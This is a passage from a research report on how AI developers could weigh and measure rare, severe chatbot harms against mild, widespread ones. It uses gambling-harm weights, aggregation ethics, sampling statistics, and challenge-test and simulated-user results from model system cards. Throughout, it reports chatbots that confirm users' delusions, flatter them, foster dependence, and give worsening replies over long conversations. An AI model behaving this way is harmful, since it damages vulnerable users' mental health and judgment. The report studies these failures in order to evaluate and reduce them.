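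In *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility*, Browne, Russell and colleagues (2022) tried the indirect method on 2,603 Australian gamblers from an online panel. Participants answered a general health questionnaire covering pain, energy, mood and social life, and the researchers adjusted for drinking, smoking, drug use and psychiatric diagnoses. Problem gamblers had lost 0.099 on the utility scale and low-risk gamblers 0.005. The ratio of about 20 is well above nine, so by this measure problem gamblers carry more of the burden than the low-risk group.

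| Group | Share of harm, direct weights | Share of harm, indirect weights |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamblers | 50% | 15% |
| Moderate-risk gamblers | 35% | 53% |
| Problem gamblers | 15% | 33% |

The new weights support the suspicion that 0.13 was too high for low-risk gamblers. Under them, though, two thirds of the harm still falls on people who aren't problem gamblers.

The low-risk figure is also very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a gain of about 0.007 to a loss of about 0.017. If the true loss were 0.017, a problem gambler's loss would be only six times as large, and the low-risk group would carry the larger total burden again. When Browne and colleagues sorted the same people by the ten-question harm screen instead, the most harmed group had lost 0.109 each and the least harmed group 0.020, a ratio of 5.5. The least harmed group had about eight times as many people, so the mild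 cases added up to more harm than the severe ones.

The indirect method may also miss some harm. Even a ruinous gambling problem may not cause physical pain, so a questionnaire with questions about pain measures its harm only crudely. If gambling losses make someone depressed, adjusting for depression removes part of the harm the researchers want to measure.

### What deaths do to the calculation

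Both sets of gambling weights describe only living people, so they don't count deaths. *'Playing to extinction'* reports that investigators identified 4.2% of suicides in Victoria and 19.4% in Hong Kong as gambling-related. The percentages may differ partly because the two places investigate deaths differently.

Suppose a state like Victoria has 700 suicides a year, each person who dies loses 40 years of life, and all the gambling-related suicides are among problem gamblers. At Victoria's rate, about 29 of the suicides would be gambling-related, for a total loss of nearly 1,200 years of life. Adding those years to the indirect estimates would raise problem gamblers' share of the burden from 33% to 37%. At Hong Kong's rate, their share would be 47%.

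These calculations treat gambling as the cause of every death, which may be wrong. *Suicide and Mortality in Individuals with Gambling Disorder and Matched Case controls* used Swedish national registers to compare patients diagnosed with gambling disorder with people of the same age, sex and municipality. Among the patients, 1.2% died by suicide, compared with 0.3% of the others. After the researchers allowed for other factors, gambling disorder no longer had a significant link with suicide, though substance use disorder did among men. The study included only 63 suicides, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

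Deaths matter even more when the mild harm is very small. If a mild case of reality distortion takes away one day of healthy life, a death that takes away 40 years is as bad as 14,600 mild cases. With 22 mild cases for every severe one, the severe cases would do more total harm if one in about 670 led to a death, even if the rest did no harm. If a mild case takes away only an hour, one death in 16,000 severe cases would be enough. A developer that leaves out deaths because they are too rare to measure may therefore badly misjudge whether severe or mild cases do more harm.

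### Weighing dependence and false belief

Factors besides stigma may bias time trade-off answers. People struggle to imagine living with a condition, and they may compare the person described with someone in perfect health, though few people are. The gamblers in the 2022 study had an average utility of 0.77, close to the figure in a national survey. Anyone who compared them with someone in perfect health would attribute to gambling much of the ill health that people have anyway.

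Dependence on a chatbot would be especially hard to judge from a description. In Sharma and colleagues' scheme, a mild case might be checking the chatbot habitually, and a severe case is being unable to get through the day without it. The researchers caution that relying on something, or losing a skill to it, is not always harmful. Few people are worse off because they use GPS and can't navigate by the stars. Panelists who read about someone who asks a chatbot before every decision may rate their own disapproval rather than how badly that person's life is going.

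False beliefs cause the opposite problem for the indirect method. Someone who thinks a chatbot has helped them uncover a conspiracy may report excellent health and a new sense of purpose, so a weight based only on their own answers could be close to zero. But much of the harm falls on the relatives they accuse, and the gambling study by Browne and colleagues did not measure harm to others.

There is also a difficulty with people who are already ill. Severe alcohol use disorder has a weight of 0.57, and one estimate for problem gambling is 0.46. Someone with both can't have a weight of 1.03, which would be worse than death. Browne and colleagues explain that researchers often multiply the health that remains instead:

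combined weight = 1 − (1 − 0.57) × (1 − 0.46) = 0.77

The formula gives sensible totals, but it makes a new harm count for less in someone who is already unwell. If dependence on a chatbot had a weight of 0.10, it would add 0.10 to a healthy user's total but only 0.06 to the total of a user with moderate depression (weight 0.396). A developer that used the formula without considering this would value protecting vulnerable users less than protecting healthy ones.

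Since no method is reliable for these harms, it makes sense to try a range of weights and see whether the decision changes. If the break-even ratio is 22 and experts say a severe case is between 50 and 500 times as bad as a mild one, every weight in their range leads to the same decision. If their answers run from 5 to 500, the decision depends on which weight is used.

### Adding up, with or without extra weight for the worst off

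Even perfect weights would not settle the moral question of how much one severe harm should count against many mild ones. Suppose a chatbot with a million users has two problems, and the developer can fix only one this year. The chatbot confirms delusions, which leads 100 users to have a breakdown and lose 150 days of healthy life each. It also flatters people who have quarrelled, which causes 200,000 users to lose a tenth of a day each. Nobody can tell in advance which users will be harmed.

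If we simply add up the days, fixing the flattery takes priority, because the flattery accounts for 20,000 days and the delusions account for 15,000. The principle is that everyone's wellbeing matters equally, so sparing two people a day of illness is twice as important as sparing one.

The main objection to simply adding up harms is that enough trivial ones could outweigh any tragedy. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined that Jones, a worker in a television station's transmitter room, is trapped under equipment and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing Jones at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thought we should rescue Jones however many people are watching, but if we simply added up the harms, a large enough audience would justify leaving Jones there until the match ended. Hart points out that the same would be true if each viewer suffered only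 a fleeting itch.

In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans, by cost-effectiveness. They recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for life-threatening appendicitis, and the public was outraged (Voorhoeve, 2015, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*).

One response is to give extra weight to people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. If each day lost in a breakdown counts double, the delusions score 30,000 and the developer should fix them first. But doubling is a moral choice that no survey can settle, and here any multiplier above about 1.33 reverses the ranking. The original objection also remains, because even with double weight, the flattery would come first again if it affected more than 300,000 people.

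Giving absolute priority to the worst off, known as maximin, avoids that result but has a serious drawback. Voorhoeve notes that it implies we should save one person from death rather than any number of people from paraplegia.

### Limited aggregation

Many people want to add up serious harms but not trivial ones. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) calls this principle "Aggregate Relevant Claims". Under it, we add up people's claims to be helped, but count a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

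In the 2015 paper, Voorhoeve offers a test for deciding which claims count. Imagine being the person with the weaker claim, as selfish as morality allows. If you could still decently put yourself first, your claim counts. You may spend your own money to avoid paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but you may not spend it to avoid a headache. In an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophers and philosophy students, 64% gave the answers that fit this principle in both cases. Only about 5% thought that enough headaches could outweigh a death. (The sample was not representative even of philosophers.)

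By this test, nobody could decently insist on being spared a slightly longer quarrel if it meant that a stranger had a five-month breakdown. The developer should therefore fix the delusions rather than the flattery, even if the flattery affected every user.

This principle has an odd consequence when there are more than two options. A severed finger might be too small a harm to count against a death but large enough to count against paraplegia. If we can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger, we might have to save the billion. But if saving one person from death were a third option, the fingers would no longer count, and we should save the thousand from paraplegia. So an option that we don't take changes our choice between the other two. A developer could reverse its choice between two safety projects after learning about a third that it won't pursue.

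Voorhoeve replies that promises work the same way. You may keep your spare room empty instead of housing a refugee. But if you have promised the room to a friend, you may no longer keep it empty, though you may still give it to the refugee instead.

Horton (2021) reviews views of this kind in *Partial aggregation in ethics* and finds that they have difficulties with cases involving large numbers of people. Horton has also posed a dilemma, which Hart sets out and tries to answer in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. On one side of the dilemma, combining two decisions can reverse both, so that we should no longer help the groups we were right to help when we made each decision separately. A developer might then choose differently depending on whether it set its testing budget monthly or yearly.

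A more practical objection is that health services do treat minor ailments, and few people mind. Voorhoeve answers that a minor ailment sometimes becomes dangerous, as when a cold leads to a lung infection, and that these rare serious cases count. Likewise, if one in 2,000 of the people affected by chatbot flattery lost a marriage and had a breakdown as a result, there would be 100 breakdowns, as many as the delusions cause. A developer can't dismiss a mild harm as trivial until it knows how often that harm leads to a severe one.

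### Prior risk or final outcome

Under contractualism, Scanlon's wider theory, we must be able to justify our choices to each person separately, without pooling people's complaints. But the strength of a person's complaint can depend on whether we assess it before or after the harm occurs. Beforehand, each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 150 days to a breakdown, an expected loss of 0.015 days. Each also has a one in five chance of losing a tenth of a day to flattery, an expected loss of 0.02 days. Every user therefore has reason to want the flattery fixed if we judge by prior risk. If we judge by the final outcome instead, the strongest complaint comes from someone who lost 150 days, so the developer should fix the delusions.

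In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) applies the prior-risk version to the conflict between helping those in most danger and doing the most good. John argues that this version fits our intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of our intuitions.

Knowing more about users can change the answer. Suppose the developer discovers that all the breakdowns will occur among 1,000 users with a history of psychosis. Each of them has a one in ten chance of a breakdown, an expected loss of 15 days, and now has by far the strongest complaint. The number of people harmed is the same as before, but the prior-risk view now puts the delusions first. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that such views give moral importance to irrelevant information about who people are.

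It's also unclear what one person's risk is. John asks whether it is a quantity we can measure, like blood pressure. The same user might have a 1 in 10,000 risk when counted as a member of the public and a 1 in 10 risk when counted as someone with a history of psychosis. A developer that never looked for high-risk users could use the lower figure for everyone.

Judging by the final outcome has a different weakness. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many of the principles philosophers have proposed as alternatives to adding up harms and benefits still add them up in another form. The rest, Fried says, would forbid almost all ordinary risky activities. A chatbot with a million users will probably contribute to a serious injury sooner or later. If that person's complaint always outweighed the smaller benefits to everyone else, nobody could release a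 chatbot. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that considers both the harm people suffer and the risks they face.

Thompson questions whether Rose's paradox is about conflicts between people. The people burdened by a preventive measure are often the same people it protects, so deciding whether to adopt it resembles one person's choice about a small risk. Suppose a warning in every conversation would prevent all the breakdowns, but would annoy each user as much as losing 0.02 days. If everyone has the same risk, each user bears the equivalent of 0.02 lost days to avoid an expected loss of 0.015 days. On Thompson's argument, the developer could be justified in leaving the warning out. That argument is much weaker once the developer knows who is at risk, because leaving the warning out would then spare most users a little annoyance by exposing a vulnerable few to breakdowns.

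### Looking only at the worst-off 1%

A developer could also ignore the average across all users and instead average the losses of the 1% who lose most. Financial firms use a similar measure, called expected shortfall, to judge how bad their worst losses could be. In a million users, the top 1% is 10,000 people. They lose 15,000 days to the delusions, or 1.5 days each on average, and 0.1 days each to the flattery. By this measure, the developer should fix the delusions.

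Averaging over the whole tail is important because a developer that checked only the 99th percentile would conclude that flattery was a worse problem than delusions. The user exactly at that percentile may lose a tenth of a day to flattery but loses nothing to delusions, since only one user in 10,000 has a breakdown.

The main objection to this rule is that it ignores everyone else. It gives flattery the same score whether it hurts 10,000 people or a million. The choice of 1% is also arbitrary. If the developer looked at the worst-off 15% instead, the two harms would be equal, and with any larger group the ranking would reverse. At 20%, for example, those users would lose an average of 0.075 days to the delusions and 0.1 to the flattery.

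Developers often can't measure individual losses, so they may compare groups instead and judge the chatbot by the group that does worst. This works well if they know about the 1,000 users with a history of psychosis, who lose 15 days each on average. If they divide users only by country or age, the mental breakdowns may be spread so evenly that no group stands out.

The table shows which problem the developer would fix first under each rule. In the last column, the choice is between the delusions and a dependence on the chatbot so severe that 2,000 users each lose 30 days of healthy life. That loss is plausibly serious enough to count against a five-month breakdown.

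| Rule | Delusions or flattery, nobody knows who is at risk | Delusions or flattery, the 1,000 users at risk are known | Delusions or dependence, nobody knows who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple summation | Flattery | Flattery | Dependence |
| Double weight for breakdowns | Delusions | Delusions | Dependence |
| Limited aggregation | Delusions | Delusions | Dependence |
| Prior risk | Flattery | Delusions | Dependence |
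| Final outcome, strongest complaint | Delusions | Delusions | Delusions |
| Worst-off 1% | Delusions | Delusions | Dependence |

The rules lead to the most different results when the milder harm is tiny and nobody knows who is at risk of the severe one. Nearly all of them give the same result for dependence, because it is serious for each person and people lose four times as many days to it in total. So a developer might find out whether each person loses an hour or a month to its "mild" harm before arguing about moral theory.

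## How can a laboratory measure a harm that affects one user in a thousand?

A developer can look for a rare harm in production traffic or write test conversations designed to bring it out. Written tests need far fewer conversations, but only production traffic shows how often the harm happens in real use, and the developer may have to search millions of messages to find enough cases.

### Random samples

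The simplest method is to draw messages at random and count the relevant ones. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain one such message on average, but more than a third of such samples would contain none. A developer would need to sample about ten million messages to collect 1,000 examples.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of relevant cases, not on the total sample size. With 100 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 20% in either direction, and with 1,000 it is about 6%. Comparing two models also takes a lot of data. If the current model fails in one message in 10,000 and a new one fails a fifth less often, the developer would need about 3.5 million messages from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

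These figures hold only if every message is separate evidence, but one person can write many of the relevant messages. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied contained more than 20,000 messages per person on average. If 1,000 examples come from 50 such people, the developer has evidence from only 50 people. For a harm that affects one user in a thousand, sampling users at random makes more sense than sampling messages. A million users would include about 1,000 affected ones, but a person or a program would have to read all million users' conversations to find them.

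### Showing that a failure is rare

Sometimes a developer only wants to show that a failure is rarer than some limit. If a model fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 crisis conversations, a developer needs about 3,000 of them with no failures. For a limit of one in 10,000 it needs about 30,000. If one failure turns up, it needs about 47,000 with no others.

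The trials have to come from the situation that the limit describes. Nearly all randomly chosen messages are about everyday topics such as recipes and spreadsheets. If one message in 10,000 comes from someone in crisis, a developer would have to search 300 million messages to find 30,000 such messages. Developers therefore write or simulate most of these conversations, and the result applies to real users only as far as the simulated crises resemble real ones.

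Grading errors weaken the result too. If the grader misses one failure in five, 30,000 apparently clean trials show only that the model fails less than once in 8,000. Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 matters for a product with hundreds of millions of users. If 1.2 million people a week each have one conversation with signs of suicidal planning, a model with that rate would fail 120 of them.

### Finding cases with a classifier

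Nobody can read ten million messages, so developers use a classifier, a model that labels each message automatically. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of true cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other messages. In a million messages with 100 true cases, it flags 99 of them and about 1,000 others:

precision = 99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

Precision is the share of a classifier's flags that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it catches, which is 99% here. The same classifier has very different precision for common and rare problems.

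| True cases | Correct flags per million messages | Wrong flags per million messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

OpenAI says in a footnote to its figures on distress that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, much as a highly accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

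A developer can correct its count by subtracting the false flags it expects, but only if it knows the false-flag rate almost exactly. In the last row of the table, the classifier flags 1,099 messages. Using the correct rate of 0.1%, the developer subtracts 1,000 and gets close to the true figure of 100. If it believes the rate is 0.09%, it gets about 200, and if it believes the rate is 0.11%, it gets a negative number. Errors this small are hard to avoid, so any published prevalence for a problem this rare could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

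Having experts check some of the flags is safer. If they examine 400 at random and find that 36 are right, the developer can estimate that the classifier caught about 99 true cases, give or take 31. This corrects for the false flags but not for the cases the classifier missed.

Counting users instead of messages makes false flags a bigger problem, because each message is another chance for an error. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000 at random, someone who sends 100 messages a week has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. If one user in 1,000 is at risk and everyone sends 100 messages, only about 1% of flagged users are at risk. A developer could count only users with three or more flags, since random errors rarely affect the same person three times. But many errors aren't random, and a novelist writing about psychosis might be flagged repeatedly.

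### Oversampling and reweighting

Researchers can learn more from the same number of interviews or transcripts by sampling a larger share of the group of interest than of other groups, then correcting for the imbalance. Forrest and McHale did this in their study of British online gambling. Each of the seven operators listed its customers and the number of days on which each had gambled. Forrest and McHale requested 20,000 accounts from each operator, with 7,000 (35%) from the small group who had gambled on at least 100 days and only 1,000 (5%) from the very large group who had gambled once.

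They then gave each account a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. An account with a 1 in 10 chance represents 10 accounts, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance represents 1,000. The weights also adjusted for the operators' different sizes. The weighted sample could then represent all the operators' British accounts without overstating how common frequent gamblers were.

Of the imaginary chatbot's million users, 10,000 are at high risk, with a 20% chance of serious harm, and the other 990,000 have a 1% chance. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about ten high-risk ones, too few to estimate their risk. The developer could instead interview 500 people from each group, but without weighting the results by each group's share of users, it would estimate that about 10.5% of all users are seriously harmed, when the actual figure is about 1.2%.

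| | High-risk users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 500 | 500 |
| Cases found, on average | 100 | 5 |
| Weight of each interview | 20 | 1,980 |
| Estimated cases among all users | 2,000 | 9,900 |

High-risk users account for 95% of the cases in the raw interviews but 17% after weighting, which is the correct share. A developer that forgot the weights would conclude that nearly all the harm fell on high-risk users, when most of it falls on everyone else.

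The table also shows that oversampling can make an estimate less precise. The estimate of 9,900 comes from only five people, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 3,000 to 23,000. To estimate the total number of cases as precisely as possible with 1,000 interviews, the developer should interview only about 40 high-risk users, which is four times their share of the population but far fewer than 500. The right amount of oversampling therefore depends on whether the developer wants to know how badly high-risk users fare or how much harm there is altogether.

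The method also needs a good way to sort people beforehand. Gambling companies know how many days each customer has gambled, while a chatbot developer may have only its classifier. Suppose experts check all 1,099 flagged messages from the earlier example and 10,000 of the 998,901 unflagged ones, and find no true cases in the unflagged sample. By the rule of three, up to three in 10,000 unflagged messages could still be true cases, or about 300 in all, three times as many as the classifier caught. The developer could narrow this range by checking more of the messages that the classifier nearly flagged, where missed cases are most likely.

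### Scores on challenge tests

A challenge test uses only difficult conversations, so the laboratory doesn't have to search for rare cases. In October 2025, OpenAI published results for the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three harms. An automated grader checked whether the replies followed OpenAI's written guidelines. OpenAI also estimated how much less often the October version's replies fell short in production traffic than the August version's.

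| Harm | August score | October score | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

All three tests correctly showed that the new version was better, but on two of them the improvement was larger than in real conversations. The scores also depend heavily on which cases the testers choose. On a separate set of conversations with signs of suicidal intent, OpenAI scored the same two versions at 87% and 93%.

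Psychiatrists and psychologists also found that the October version gave 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide than the older GPT-4o, 39% fewer about other mental-health problems and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. But they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. A score of 91% therefore shows how closely a model follows one developer's guidelines, and some clinicians would grade the same replies differently. One reason, Anthropic points out, is that users' intentions in such conversations are often ambiguous.

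Newer system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, still use tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a self-harm test that uses difficult examples from production data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released in July, scored 94.5%, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5. By August an updated Sol had scored 93.4%, but OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards because its policies, graders and test cases change.

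OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) adds test conversations in which no single message reveals that the user may intend harm. OpenAI runs these tests with and without a safeguard that gives the model warning signs from the user's other conversations. Anthropic also tests single messages. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), the model gave harmless replies to 99.3% of risky messages about suicide and self-harm.

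### Why failure rates can't be multiplied by prevalence

These scores don't measure how often a model fails in real conversations, because OpenAI chose test conversations that models tend to fail. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, applying the October model's 9% failure rate on the suicide test to all of them gives 108,000 people a week. But suppose conversations like those in the test make up 2% of real ones about suicidal planning, and the model fails in 9% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It then fails in about 0.28% of all these conversations, or about 3,300 a week if each person has one.

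The 2% is a made-up figure, and a developer can't work out the real one from the test. Forrest and McHale could correct for their oversampling because they knew each account's chance of selection. A challenge test also oversamples, but it has no weights that would allow the same correction. OpenAI repeats in each card that the error rates don't represent average production traffic.

Even an accurate failure rate would not measure how many people are harmed. A reply can fail by omitting a helpline or by describing a method of suicide, and most people who get a poor reply will not be injured by it. The number of people who get at least one bad reply could also be higher than this calculation suggests, because one person may have many such conversations. Someone who has 50, each with a 0.28% chance of failure, has a 13% chance of getting at least one bad reply.

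Both companies also test their models without some of the protections that users get. Anthropic does this to see the model's underlying tendencies. Every conversation on claude.ai, its consumer site, starts with written instructions called a system prompt, and Fable 5.1's harmless rate on risky messages rose with it from 99.3% to 100%.

The choice of cases can also make a new model look safer than it is. OpenAI collects many of its hard cases from conversations in which existing models gave poor replies. If a new model has different weaknesses, few of these cases will test them, so it can score better than the old model without being safer.

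### How risk builds over a long conversation

A test of single replies can miss a harm that develops slowly. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that chatbot users in trouble often drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, even when no single reply is obviously unsafe. They may also sleep less, see fewer people and use the chatbot compulsively. Morrin compares testing only for dangerous replies to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice.

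Longer conversations carry more risk even if the model's behaviour never gets worse. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being seriously harmful, a conversation with ten replies has a 1% chance of containing one, and a conversation with 300 has a 26% chance. The risk per reply may also rise. In a 40-turn test of requests for suicide and self-harm instructions, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation went on. The October version was more stable, and OpenAI estimated that its latest models at the time stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

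Many harmful cases involve hundreds of exchanges, so even a 40-turn test is short. Morrin notes that researchers often settle for about five turns, partly because longer tests cost more and are harder to grade. Morrin recommends checking short tests against occasional long ones, and recording the turn at which the first warning sign appears instead of giving the whole conversation one grade.

### Simulated users

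A fixed script can't respond to what the chatbot says, so developers now use other models to play the user. At Anthropic, policy experts describe a person, including their aims and tactics, and an older Claude model writes that person's messages. The conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

Fable 5.1 passed 60% of these conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 99.3% of single messages. The greater number of replies alone doesn't explain such a large drop. If the model had a 0.7% chance of failing on each reply, it would pass 90% of 15-reply conversations. To pass only 60%, it would have to fail on about 3.3% of replies. Either the model gets worse as a conversation develops or the simulated conversations are much harder than the single messages, but we can't tell which from these scores.

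The pass rate was 94% with the system prompt on claude.ai and 60% without it. The lower rate matters for companies that build their own products on the model, because they may not write such careful instructions. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, which they consider undesirable, but always in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human help, so the failed responses were not necessarily dangerous.

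The margin of error on the 60% is 14 points, about what one would expect from 50 conversations. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, passed 54%, so the test doesn't show which model is better. If their true rates are 60% and 54%, Anthropic would need about 1,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

OpenAI also uses simulated users, who try to lead the model into unsafe replies. The table compares their results with those from fixed conversations.

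| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Mental health, simulated users | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 98.5% | 91.5% | 95.3% |

On self-harm, Sol did better than GPT-5.5 in fixed conversations but slightly worse with simulated users. A developer with only the first test would have seen an improvement. (GPT-6 Astra later beat Sol on all three simulated-user tests.)

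These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI reports the share of replies that are safe and Anthropic reports the share of conversations with no failures. If 85.6% of replies were safe and failures fell at random, only 21% of ten-reply conversations would have no failures. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real share would be higher.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

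In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to contribute to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done and what followed. It then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 user groups, defined by age, gender and income, which produced 2,160 scenarios.

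GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages, following clinical models of how each condition develops from early signs to a crisis. The researchers sent these messages to four chatbots, and GPT-5-mini classified each reply as making harm more likely, less likely or neither. It classified 37% of the replies after the opening small talk as making harm more likely and 53% as making it less likely.

The chatbots often handled early trouble badly. Excluding neutral replies, 52% of replies helped at the first stage of a crisis and 65% at the fourth. The share was lowest, at 49%, at a fifth stage that only the homicide scenarios had. The rise between the first and fourth stages seems to conflict with the finding that chatbots get worse in long conversations, but the later messages in these scenarios were also more explicit, and an obvious crisis is easier to recognise. A test limited to obvious crises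 would not detect these early failures.

One author with a background in psychology checked a random subset of the scenarios for clinical plausibility. This is fairly weak validation, since a plausible conversation may still be unlike the ones vulnerable people have. GPT-5 wrote the user's messages in advance, so the crisis deepened however well the chatbot replied. The grader received a description of the expected harm but not the earlier conversation, so it could not judge how replies built on one another. GPT-5 was also one of the four chatbots tested, and it got the best results. It may have been the best of the four, but it was answering messages it had written itself, and a smaller model from the same family graded the answers.

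The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because all 157,054 turns derive from 18 cases. It therefore provides little evidence about kinds of harm that journalists and courts had not yet reported.

A more basic problem, Morrin argues, is that a transcript doesn't reveal a person's mental state. Some of the psychiatric patients at highest risk say the least, and some who sound very disturbed are in no danger. Morrin therefore wants researchers to follow real people as well. After a conversation, researchers could ask people how certain they feel about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how strongly they want to continue the conversation and, later, how they slept. With consent, researchers could also link transcripts to health records. Comparing these outcomes with the grades from simulated conversations would show whether the tests measure anything that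 matters to patients.

### Forecasting rare failures before release

OpenAI can estimate a new model's failure rate in real use before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allowed this use of their data. It deleted the last reply in each conversation, had Sol write a new one, and used an automated grader to check for violations of OpenAI's policies. Unlike challenge-test scores, the results estimate how common violations would be, because the sample was random.

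OpenAI forecast that 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate its harassment policy. It also forecast that violations of its sexual-content policy would rise from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, and that unacceptable mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The forecast improvement in mental health is much smaller than the improvement with simulated users, where failures fell from 18% of replies to 0.9%. The two tests may define failure differently, but the contrast is another reason not to assume that ordinary use will improve as much as hard cases.

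OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 replace its own replies and comparing the violation rate in the new replies with the rate in the originals. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for the rarest violations. This is a stronger check than asking an expert whether a conversation looks plausible.

The method still needs large samples. A developer would need about 300,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.03% to 0.02% by OpenAI's standard of significance. That standard is also lenient, because it allows a one in ten chance of a false alarm for each kind of violation. If a developer checked ten kinds whose rates had not changed, it would expect one to appear to have changed. And since the new model writes only the last reply, the method can't show how the conversation would have gone if that model had written every reply.

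A developer can also try to extrapolate from a small test. It estimates the chance of a bad reply to each prompt, then looks at how the highest chance rises as it adds prompts. Suppose the worst of 10 prompts fails once in 10,000 tries, the worst of 100 fails once in 1,000 and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 100. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will fail one time in ten, and 100,000 prompts will probably include one that fails nearly every time. The developer would get this warning even if asking each of the 1,000 prompts once had produced no failures. But the forecast assumes that the pattern continues and that the test prompts resemble what users will ask. A new kind of user, or a new trick for getting around the model's training, could make the forecast far too optimistic.

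### Mild harms need large randomised comparisons

Some of these methods also work for mild, widespread harms. Sharma and colleagues found mild reality distortion in about one in 60 Claude conversations, so a random sample of 60,000 would contain about 1,000 examples. If a classifier had the error rates used earlier, about 94% of the conversations it flagged would be real examples. A laboratory can also use a challenge test to check whether one model flatters people more than another.

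None of this shows how much a mild problem hurts people. A transcript may show that a chatbot took the user's side in a quarrel, but not whether the user was lonelier a month later. Some users would have been lonelier anyway. To separate the chatbot's effect from other causes, researchers have to randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot and compare the groups afterwards.

The table gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

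| Difference between the two groups | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Average wellbeing differs by 0.10 standard deviations | 1,600 |
| Average wellbeing differs by 0.02 standard deviations | 39,000 |
| Serious harm affects 2 in 1,000 people instead of 1 | 24,000 |
| Serious harm affects 31 in 1,000 people instead of 30 | 460,000 |

The sample needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting an effect one fifth as large takes 25 times as many people. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand can reduce the number of people needed, by about half if their scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7.

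The last two rows both describe a harm to one extra user in a thousand. The harm is much harder to detect when another 30 people in every thousand would have had the same outcome for other reasons, as with a period of severe depression. A developer could reduce the number of these unrelated cases by looking for a more specific outcome, such as a delusion about the chatbot itself, which few people would have otherwise.

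Academic researchers can rarely recruit 39,000 people, let alone 460,000, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can. It could randomly assign users to one of two acceptable versions of a model and survey their wellbeing a month later. Morrin proposes supervised experiments of this kind to compare levels of sycophancy or ways of ending a worrying conversation. If 5% of users answered the survey, a company would have to assign about 780,000 people to each version to detect a difference in wellbeing of 0.02 standard deviations.

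People who are doing badly may also be less likely to answer surveys. In the follow-up by Suh and colleagues, those who dropped out were more likely to have reported a mental-health condition. If one version of a chatbot caused its most distressed users to stop answering, the average wellbeing of the remaining respondents could rise. The company would therefore have to compare response rates between versions as well as the answers themselves.

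## When should a harm to a small group stop or delay a release?

The leading AI developers have published rules for holding back a model that could help cause a catastrophe. Those rules don't cover a model that harms a small share of its users one at a time. OpenAI tests how new models respond to suicidal, delusional or dependent users, but it hasn't said what score would stop a release.

### Thresholds for catastrophes

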